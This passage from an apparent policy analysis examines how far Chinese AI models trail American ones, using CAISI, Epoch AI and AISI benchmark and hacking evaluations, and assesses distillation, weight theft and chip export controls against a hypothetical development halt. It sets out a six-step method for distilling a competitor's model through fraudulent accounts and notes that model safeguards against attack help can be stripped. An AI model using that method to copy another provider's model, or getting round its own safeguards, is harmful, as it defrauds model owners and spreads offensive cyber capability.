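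DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers have had little chance to train on them. In one of these, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test.

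| Chinese model | Released | American model at the same level | Lag | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |

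These figures show no steady trend. The lag doubled in late 2025 because the leading Chinese models released between July and December all scored about 145, while the best American scores kept rising. CAISI saw the same plateau when it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's August model. GLM-5.2 then closed part of the gap.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier seems to have sped up.

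Some widely reported figures make the gap look tiny. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence had it falling from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A gap in percent says little about time, and it shrinks automatically when the leading models approach full marks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much depends on the test:

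| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 99% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 93% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 80% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39% | 66% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21% | 57% |

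The two models perform almost equally well on school and university questions. They differ most on long programming and hacking tasks, which are closer to the abilities a halt would be meant to prevent.

### Hacking after Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test case because it has a clear date, April 2026, and a clear dangerous ability. Before it appeared, China was catching up in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in internal tests that the best open-weight models of 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. By mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks.

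But AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the first good chance to find out, and the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. In ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

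Kimi K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so completing the attack shows an ability to attack small, poorly protected companies.

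As of August 2026, the institutes had not found a Chinese model that matched the best American ones at hacking. If the earlier lag of four to seven months held, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would be due between August and November. A Chinese company could also have built a model that good and kept it private, so that it never appeared in these tests.

A Chinese model with matching abilities would probably not stay in China. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Once such a model was released, a government trying to keep this ability from both Beijing and criminals would have failed to keep it from either.

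### Why the models are closer than the chips

A lead of several times in compute is roughly consistent with a lead of several months in models. At the frontier, effective compute has grown roughly twelvefold a year, with training compute growing about fourfold and better methods contributing another threefold. If a follower has the same methods and a constant fraction of the leader's computing power, its lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's current level. That time in years is log R ÷ log 12, where R is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's. A ratio of six gives about nine months, ten gives 11 months, and a hundred gives less than two years. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, puts the present ratio at about six, comparing computing power in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, including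 chips abroad. A measured lag of six to eight months is a little shorter than the roughly nine months that ratio implies.

Individual training runs suggest that Chinese companies are doing better than would be expected from their chips alone. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. Under the formula, that ratio corresponds to a lag of 13 months, but Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind the frontier. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only two points higher. However, Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

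Judging by the GPT-5 comparison, Chinese developers gain about six months from factors that probably include efficient model designs and may include copying. These tests also understate the American lead, because they mostly compare publicly available models and American companies withhold some of their strongest.

### How distillation works

The kind of copying that worries American companies most is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. When the stronger model belongs to a competitor, the process goes roughly like this:

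1. The copier opens accounts with the competitor, often under false names, or buys access through a reseller.
2. It sends a very large number of prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in a big program.
3. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning and use of tools that the stronger model reveals.
4. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only what works.
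5. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers.
6. It tests the student, sees where it is still weak and sends more prompts on those subjects.

In the fifth step, the training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss:

loss = − average of log P(next token in the saved answer)

P is the probability the student assigns to the token the stronger model produced, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the student assigns probability 1 to every token the stronger model produced.

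Training a student model on a stronger model's saved answers takes very little computing power. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens. A student with 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V3, needs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on them once, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 took in total. Most of the computing goes into the long search for good answers, which the stronger model's owner has already done.

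However, a student model must already be well trained for distillation to work well. A model with little programming ability will learn to imitate the look of an expert's code without being able to write it. Anthropic accepts that a company needs some minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively, so chip controls and limits on copying reinforce each other.

Distillation can also transfer only the abilities that the stronger model shows in its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The explanation is plausible because publicly sold American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, leaving fewer examples to copy. If so, a company can keep a dangerous skill from being copied by blocking requests for it, while still selling the model's other abilities.

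### Evidence of copying

Companies regularly use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest its models' answers, and calls this industrial espionage. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also condemned the practice. Anthropic also says Chinese developers use American models as research assistants, which helps them even if they never train on the answers.

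Anthropic cites two Chinese sources in support. An article in a state-owned outlet described distillation as a "back door" that Chinese AI companies depend on, and a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, called it a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. Anthropic's paper does not estimate how many answers the accounts took or how much they improved any Chinese model. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has an interest in stressing how much they depend on copying.

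More telling evidence came in November 2026, after copying had become harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but new limits on renting foreign chips might push the release into early 2027 or later.

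The same report suggests that Z.ai can make progress without answers from American models. That week the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it perform like models three or four times the size. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the delay to GLM-5.5. That delay of a few months is consistent with the idea that copying saves Chinese companies months, but it can't show how many, because it involves only one model and had two causes.

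*U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their rules on using their models' answers to train other models, although the rules are not a general ban. Rules alone will not deter someone who already uses false names. Anthropic wants Congress to make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal and to help American companies share information about attackers. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject.

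American companies can't stop distillation completely while they sell to the public. A copier's prompts may look like a busy customer's, and blocking every suspicious account would drive away real customers. Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, or sell their best models only to customers they have checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Papers, open weights and theft

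Published papers help Chinese researchers less than they used to because the leading American companies now keep many of their methods secret. Researchers who learn a method from a paper also still have to train the model themselves.

A downloaded model transfers much more, because it is already trained. But American open-weight models have not offered China much lately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, several points below the Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July. Chinese developers have more to gain from one another's open models. If one of them openly releases a model that passes a dangerous threshold, the others can build on it at once. Anthropic says Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models closed, which would slow this spread.

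Stealing a closed model's weights would undermine a halt far more than distillation would. The thief would get everything the model can do, including skills its owner never let customers see, and could remove the safeguards. The thief could also see the probability of every possible next token, not just the token the model chose, which makes distillation into a new model much more efficient. Using the stolen model itself would require no training run, and China already has plenty of chips to run it.

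A halt would leave American companies holding their strongest models, perhaps for decades, and spies would have good reason to steal them. Governments could require companies to delete weights above the agreed level or store them offline. Otherwise, a single theft could put China above its capability ceiling within hours, regardless of its chip supply.

### What Chinese companies say about chips

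Anthropic says executives at leading Chinese AI companies have described a shortage of computing power, caused by export controls, as their main constraint. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own. Anthropic says the people who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to persuade Washington to drop them.

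The executives also have motives to stress the chip shortage, since it helps them argue for access to Nvidia chips and gives them an excuse for late products. But several companies have now told the public or their investors about specific setbacks. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad.

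By the end of the month, forecasts had turned against China. The American broadcaster CNBC reported that tighter access to Nvidia chips and the limits on distillation could widen the gap between the two countries' models through 2027. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relayed the forecast in Global Times, a state newspaper that usually plays down the controls. The article quoted a Chinese industry analyst, Xiang Ligang, who said the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He thought China could still match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

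A nine-month lag is consistent with the formula above. Rhodium Group expects that strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, along with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200, would double the American advantage in computing power from six times to 12 times in 2027. Doubling the ratio adds about three months to the lag, so China would be nine to 11 months behind instead of six to eight.

Three extra months may well be valuable to people who want a lead, but they would do little to keep China below a fixed level of capability. The formula also holds only if China keeps improving as fast as the frontier. If Chinese companies slow down while American ones don't, the gap will keep growing.

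### If China had been free to buy

Supporters of the controls sometimes answer that the current gap is the wrong thing to measure, because the United States might have no lead without the controls. Anthropic argues that China would then have had everything it needed to match or overtake the United States, since it already has talented researchers and plenty of data and cheap energy. China can also build power stations and data centres quickly. On this view, the world's largest AI clusters might now be in China if there had been no controls.

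The weak point is money. Anthropic itself writes in the same paper that Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital to compete. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, enough to buy about 3,400 H100s at that year's price. China was also a fairly small market for Nvidia while sales were legal.

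Those figures partly reflect the controls, though. Investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy the best chips, and Nvidia was selling China weakened versions for much of that time. Money has also become easier to raise. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rich enough to build very large clusters, and the Chinese government could have paid for larger ones.

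Without the controls, China would almost certainly have far more computing power today, and its models would probably be closer to the frontier or level with it. It is much less certain that China would have the largest clusters, because American companies have been willing to spend on a scale nobody in China has matched. More important for a halt, the controls already account for most of the current American lead, and China reached its present level with them in place.

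### When the leader stops

In a halt, American models would stop improving, so Chinese companies would have no newer ones to copy. But they would keep the answers they had already collected from American models, and they could collect more if American companies kept selling the models they had at the time of the halt. Withdrawing the strongest models from sale would slow the Chinese companies down, but American companies would lose the income from products that the halt might otherwise allow.

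China could therefore expect help for most of the way to the level where the Americans stopped. At its recent pace, China would reach that level in six to eight months. If tighter controls and less copying halved the pace, it would take a year or more. Chinese developers would also know that the level was reachable, which would help them decide whether to spend a year's supply of chips on one training run.

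Beyond that point, Chinese developers would have to find good answers themselves, mainly through reinforcement learning. They could then distil the improved model into a cheaper one and repeat the process. This works best where success is easy to check, as in programming, mathematics and hacking, where an attack either gets into the system or fails. Losing a teacher model would therefore probably slow them less in some dangerous skills than in subjects like law or medicine, where checking an answer takes an expert.

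How much copying helps China depends on where the Americans stop. If they stop well short of the dangerous level, copying can take China only to a safe one. But China could copy nearly all of the progress toward the dangerous level if the Americans stop only after a frightening model has made clear where that level is. Mythos Preview is a worrying precedent for this second case, because Anthropic had already trained it before deciding that it was too dangerous for general release.

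China might choose to stop at the same level, because its leaders have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. But a Chinese company could also pass the dangerous level without realising it. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. Some may test without publishing. Outsiders might not notice either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by downloading them and running them on its own servers, which it could not do with a model that a Chinese company kept closed.

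## Whether the United States and its allies would keep the controls in place

China's shortage of chips lasts only as long as several governments keep stopping their companies from selling to a very large customer. The United States, the most important of these governments, changed its policy on selling Nvidia chips to China three times in 2025, and two of the changes came after trade talks with Beijing.

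### Licensed sales since 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China. In July it let them resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied that decision to a deal in which China would ship rare-earth magnets again. Few sales followed, because Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

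On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would license the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire says fear of competition from Huawei was part of the reason. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) points to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

The licences limited Nvidia's sales to China to half the amount it sold to American customers and required it to check who its buyers were, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). The government also took 25% of the price. It collected this as an import tariff, so the chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*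 (2026) explains. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Before sales began, McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If four big Chinese internet companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

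Far fewer chips arrived, mainly because Beijing limited what its own companies could buy. By November 2026, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The Information, a technology publication, had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted companies to use the approved chips for training and to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

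On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The table's first row assumes a price of about $30,000 per chip.

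| H200s | Number | Possible training in 100 days at 40% of peak speed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter to October 2026 | 80,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Most that Beijing might approve, according to The Information | 200,000 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

These reports are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would cost about $18 billion, several times what Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

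If the number is right, Beijing could reach roughly double Greenblatt's guess for Mythos just by approving the imports. American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a new US rule would not bring the chips back. One quarter of licensed sales supplied about as much computing power as Huawei's whole Horinger site had in August.

McGuire had judged that China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington offered a much better chip, so it probably also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, although it may still have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwells. A government trying to cap China's AI capability couldn't count on Beijing to keep limiting imports. Chinese buyers certainly want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was being offered in mainland China for more than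 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier.

Large orders of chips below the legal limits can also supply a lot of computing power. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion. McGuire estimates that the most powerful chip the normal limits allow is about a ninth as powerful as an H200. If each card were that fast, the order would equal about 330,000 H100s, though graphics cards are harder to link together for training.

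### The arguments about selling

Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, where, according to McGuire, it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue before the controls. The US Treasury now has one too, since its quarter of the price of three million H200s would be about $22 billion.

Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* recounts Huang's public argument that shutting Nvidia out would hand the world's largest chip market to Chinese rivals whose products can now do much of the same work. Supporters of sales add that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will depend on an American company whose supplies Washington could later cut off. That threat would be useful in a dispute over new chips, but much less useful for enforcing a ceiling on China's AI capability, because the chips already delivered would keep working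 for years.

The Brookings article from February 2026 argues instead that AI progress had stalled, so the controls were depriving American suppliers of a market for little benefit. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and required chips that only America had. The premise that progress had stalled now looks wrong, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after the article and models have continued to improve quickly. In any case, a government ready to stop its own AI companies would have rejected the idea that danger was remote, though its allies might still believe it.

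Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said it gave away America's advantage. McGuire, who helped write the original controls in Biden's White House, stresses the shortage of chips at home. In Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he pointed out that every American AI company wanted more computing power than it could get. AI was also using so much memory that phones, televisions and computers were getting more expensive. During such a shortage, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies.

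Support for the controls can fade. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, wrote a long essay in favour of them in 2022. By 2026 he had begun to doubt them, because Chinese companies were making good models anyway and he thought a lead of three to six months mattered less than how fast each country put AI to use. McGuire answered that the controls become more punishing as training runs grow, and that faster adoption would not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. A halt would stop American training runs from growing, so this answer would do little to defend the controls during one.

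### Rare earths and the truce

China's most effective retaliation has been to restrict minerals that other countries need. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, car motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales to the United States of three other materials: gallium, germanium and antimony.

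In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. That October China announced much broader rules, which would have required licences even for some foreign goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. These rules were much like America's foreign direct product rule.

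Trump and Xi agreed to a truce three weeks later at a summit in South Korea. China suspended the October rules but kept its April licensing system, so it could restrict supplies again at short notice. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended its "affiliates rule" for a year. That export control, issued in September 2025, had extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. While the rule is suspended, a listed Chinese company can more easily buy through a subsidiary.

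The truce set a troubling precedent for anyone who wants a permanent ceiling, because it showed that China could make the United States withdraw an export control within weeks of issuing it. China's leverage should weaken as other countries build mines and refineries, which the American government has begun to fund. But new refineries take years to build, and many would not be ready if China cut off supplies at the start of a halt.

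The truce originally ran until November 2026, and the two governments have extended it to 10 January 2027. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the main source of tension had shifted from tariffs to export controls. Kennedy thought the two sides might bargain up to the January deadline.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS issued its rule on remote access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was friendly and that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries, and that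 Xi called for more cooperation to keep AI under human control.

The Shenzhen summit seems to have left the chip controls unchanged. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to basic AI safety measures and to maintain the truce, but the article is a weak source for such an important claim.

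China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the new rule, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. This is some evidence that Washington can tighten its controls without immediately losing the truce, though a complete and indefinite embargo would be a much greater provocation.

### What the allies have to lose

The United States can do a lot by itself to restrict finished chips, because its foreign direct product rule applies to advanced chip factories abroad. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

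The United States relies more on its allies' consent when it controls chipmaking machines. The December 2024 US rules claimed new authority over foreign-made machines but largely exempted Japanese and Dutch equipment, because those countries had their own controls. The exemption avoided a dispute with both governments but left them to decide which of the exempted machines China could buy.

Dutch interests differ from American ones partly because of ASML, which made about 36% of its 2024 sales in China. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that year that the American restrictions had become more economically motivated. The Dutch government extended its controls that September, but it also took over the licensing of some ASML machines from the United States.

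China has also retaliated against the Netherlands. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared losing the company's technology and production to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order after about seven weeks.

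Japan is in a similar position. Tokyo Electron has recently made more than 40% of its sales in China, and Japanese carmakers depend on Chinese minerals. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan responded by finding other suppliers, but it still buys most of its rare earths from China. Its government distrusts China at least as much as Washington does, so it is a more willing partner than one would expect from its trade figures.

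South Korea wants to protect its companies' factories in China, which need foreign tools and spare parts. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. South Korea didn't join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands in their 2023 arrangement on chipmaking equipment, and the American ban on selling HBM to China applies to Korean companies through US law. In 2025 the United States withdrew the open-ended permission that let the two companies equip their Chinese factories, then replaced it with annual licences. The need for these licences gives the United States strong leverage over South Korea, but China has leverage too because the factories are on its territory.

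An ally that refused to sell during a halt would alone lose the revenue from those sales, while every country would share the benefit of a safer world. Each ally would therefore be tempted to keep selling and leave the others to refuse. EUV machines are the exception, because no competitor could fill the order if the Dutch government blocked sales. For DUV machines, etching tools and materials, several countries would have to block sales together.

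### What happened to CoCom

Western governments ran a similar coalition for 44 years, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in Paris in 1950 to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc, and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. Any member could veto an exception.

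In 1952, during the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. But British companies wanted to trade with China, and Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957. Most other members soon followed, although the United States kept its own embargo until the early 1970s.

The allies also resisted when Washington tried to apply its law to their companies. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. Modern chips contain far more American technology than the pipeline equipment did, so the same tactic should work better now.

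The best-known violation shows how much damage one sale can do. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped four large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines could cut complicated propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. The exporters had described the machines in their paperwork as simpler models that CoCom allowed.

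An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in December 1985, but the Japanese authorities at first accepted the exporters' denials. After the case became public in 1987, two leaders of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress imposed three-year sanctions on both firms. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

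Japan then raised its penalties and hired more inspectors, so the scandal strengthened CoCom, but the Soviet shipyard kept its machines. Using export controls to keep a ceiling on China's AI capability has the same problem, because the lithography machines in one shipment that customs misses can make chips for many years.

CoCom probably helped keep Soviet computing well behind, though Soviet central planning may have contributed as much. CoCom lasted for decades, which is the best historical evidence that allies can maintain export controls that long. But its members faced a common enemy with an army in the middle of Europe and sold that enemy very little, whereas China is one of the largest trading partners of every country in today's coalition.

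CoCom also protected a lead. As Western technology advanced, the members kept removing older computers and machines from the lists, partly because so many companies were selling them elsewhere. The United States similarly approved the H200, which had been near the top of Nvidia's range two years earlier but was by then a generation old. Under a ceiling, governments would have to keep refusing to sell the same chip even when it was twenty years old and cheap.

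CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over one another's sales.

### Putting the chip limits into law

American presidents have been able to reverse chip policy quickly because BIS sets most of it by regulation. Some members of Congress want to write the limits into law. The main bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 30 April. A House committee had approved an earlier version in January by a large margin.

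The Senate bill would cancel all existing licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS would have to refuse every application until two weeks after the government gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, BIS could approve sales again, but it would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days in advance. It would also have to certify that the sale would not help China's military or spies, leave American buyers short of chips, or harm national security.

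The H200 falls below the bill's stricter threshold of 21,000 points of processing performance, so a president could still license it after taking these steps. BIS could also change the thresholds two years after submitting the strategy, if an interagency committee agreed. The bill exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, which might leave a gap for graphics cards. It does not cover chipmaking equipment.

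One of the bill's tests would require BIS to certify that a sale would not harm America's advantage over China in total installed computing power. Because the United States has most of the world's AI chips, it could sell China a great many before that advantage looked threatened, so the bill would fall far short of capping China's computing power.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Its prospects look better in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the bill's sponsors, is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles it. Republican interest has also grown, especially since Huang resigned in November. Talking Points Memo reported that a bill on tighter controls might win the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Michael McCaul, a senior House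 Republican, also expects support from both parties, according to Tao.

The White House has taken a harder line as well. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. A law would make another reversal like the one in July 2025 harder. But anger over a scandal can fade, and Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the banking committee, has already said that pressure from Trump could weaken his party's interest.

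An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate included it in a defence bill in 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December. The Act, like McGuire's argument about scarce chips, was based on the assumption that American companies would want every chip they could get.

### How a halt would change the incentives

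A halt would undermine the assumption that the controls would stay in place. American companies would have less use for the most advanced chips if they could no longer train larger models. Some demand would remain, since a halt might allow companies to keep running existing models for customers. But Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers have been expanding to supply an AI industry that expected to keep growing. They would have more manufacturing capacity than they could use, and China would be a large customer willing to pay for the chips.

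The licence conditions cap Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half of American sales, so the cap would fall if American purchases fell. But the AI OVERWATCH Act's requirement to protect supplies for American buyers would become very easy to meet, because there would be chips to spare.

The pressure on toolmakers could be worse. If ASML's sales outside China fell by half and its Chinese sales stayed at their 2024 level, China would account for more than 50% of its sales, up from 36%. The Dutch government would then be limiting China's AI capability at the expense of its most valuable company's main market. Other members of the coalition could compensate ASML, but would have to keep paying for as long as the halt lasted.

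Politicians would also need a new reason for the controls. Most American supporters now defend them as a way to win a race, and a halt would take America out of that race. The new reason would have to be that AI above a certain level is too dangerous for anyone to build. A government that had closed part of its own industry would presumably believe this strongly, and voters who had accepted that sacrifice would be angry at a company that sold the same technology to China. The controls might therefore be much stricter in the first years of a halt than they are today.

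Keeping the controls strict would get harder over time. Companies would see lost sales in their accounts every quarter, and if the halt worked, there would be no disaster to remind people why they had agreed to it. A new president who doubted the danger could approve exports within weeks, as Trump did with the H20, and the chips would stay in China even if the next president reversed the decision.

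An embargo meant to last for decades would also give China less reason to keep exporting rare earths. It has kept them flowing since the 2025 truce partly because it hopes for lower tariffs and better access to technology, and the embargo would take away much of that hope. Beijing could then stop all shipments and offer to resume them for the first US ally to sell it chipmaking machines.

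## How long a ceiling on China could last

Even if every export control stayed in place, China would keep making and smuggling chips, and better methods would let it do more with each one. How long a ceiling lasts depends on how far China is below the dangerous level and how fast these two gains, multiplied together, raise its capability.

Call the largest training run China can do now E₀, and the training compute a dangerous model would take with today's methods Eₜ. Suppose China's computing power grows by a factor of c each year, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of m. China's effective compute then grows by a factor of c × m a year, and it reaches the threshold after

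years until crossing = ln(Eₜ ÷ E₀) ÷ (ln c + ln m)

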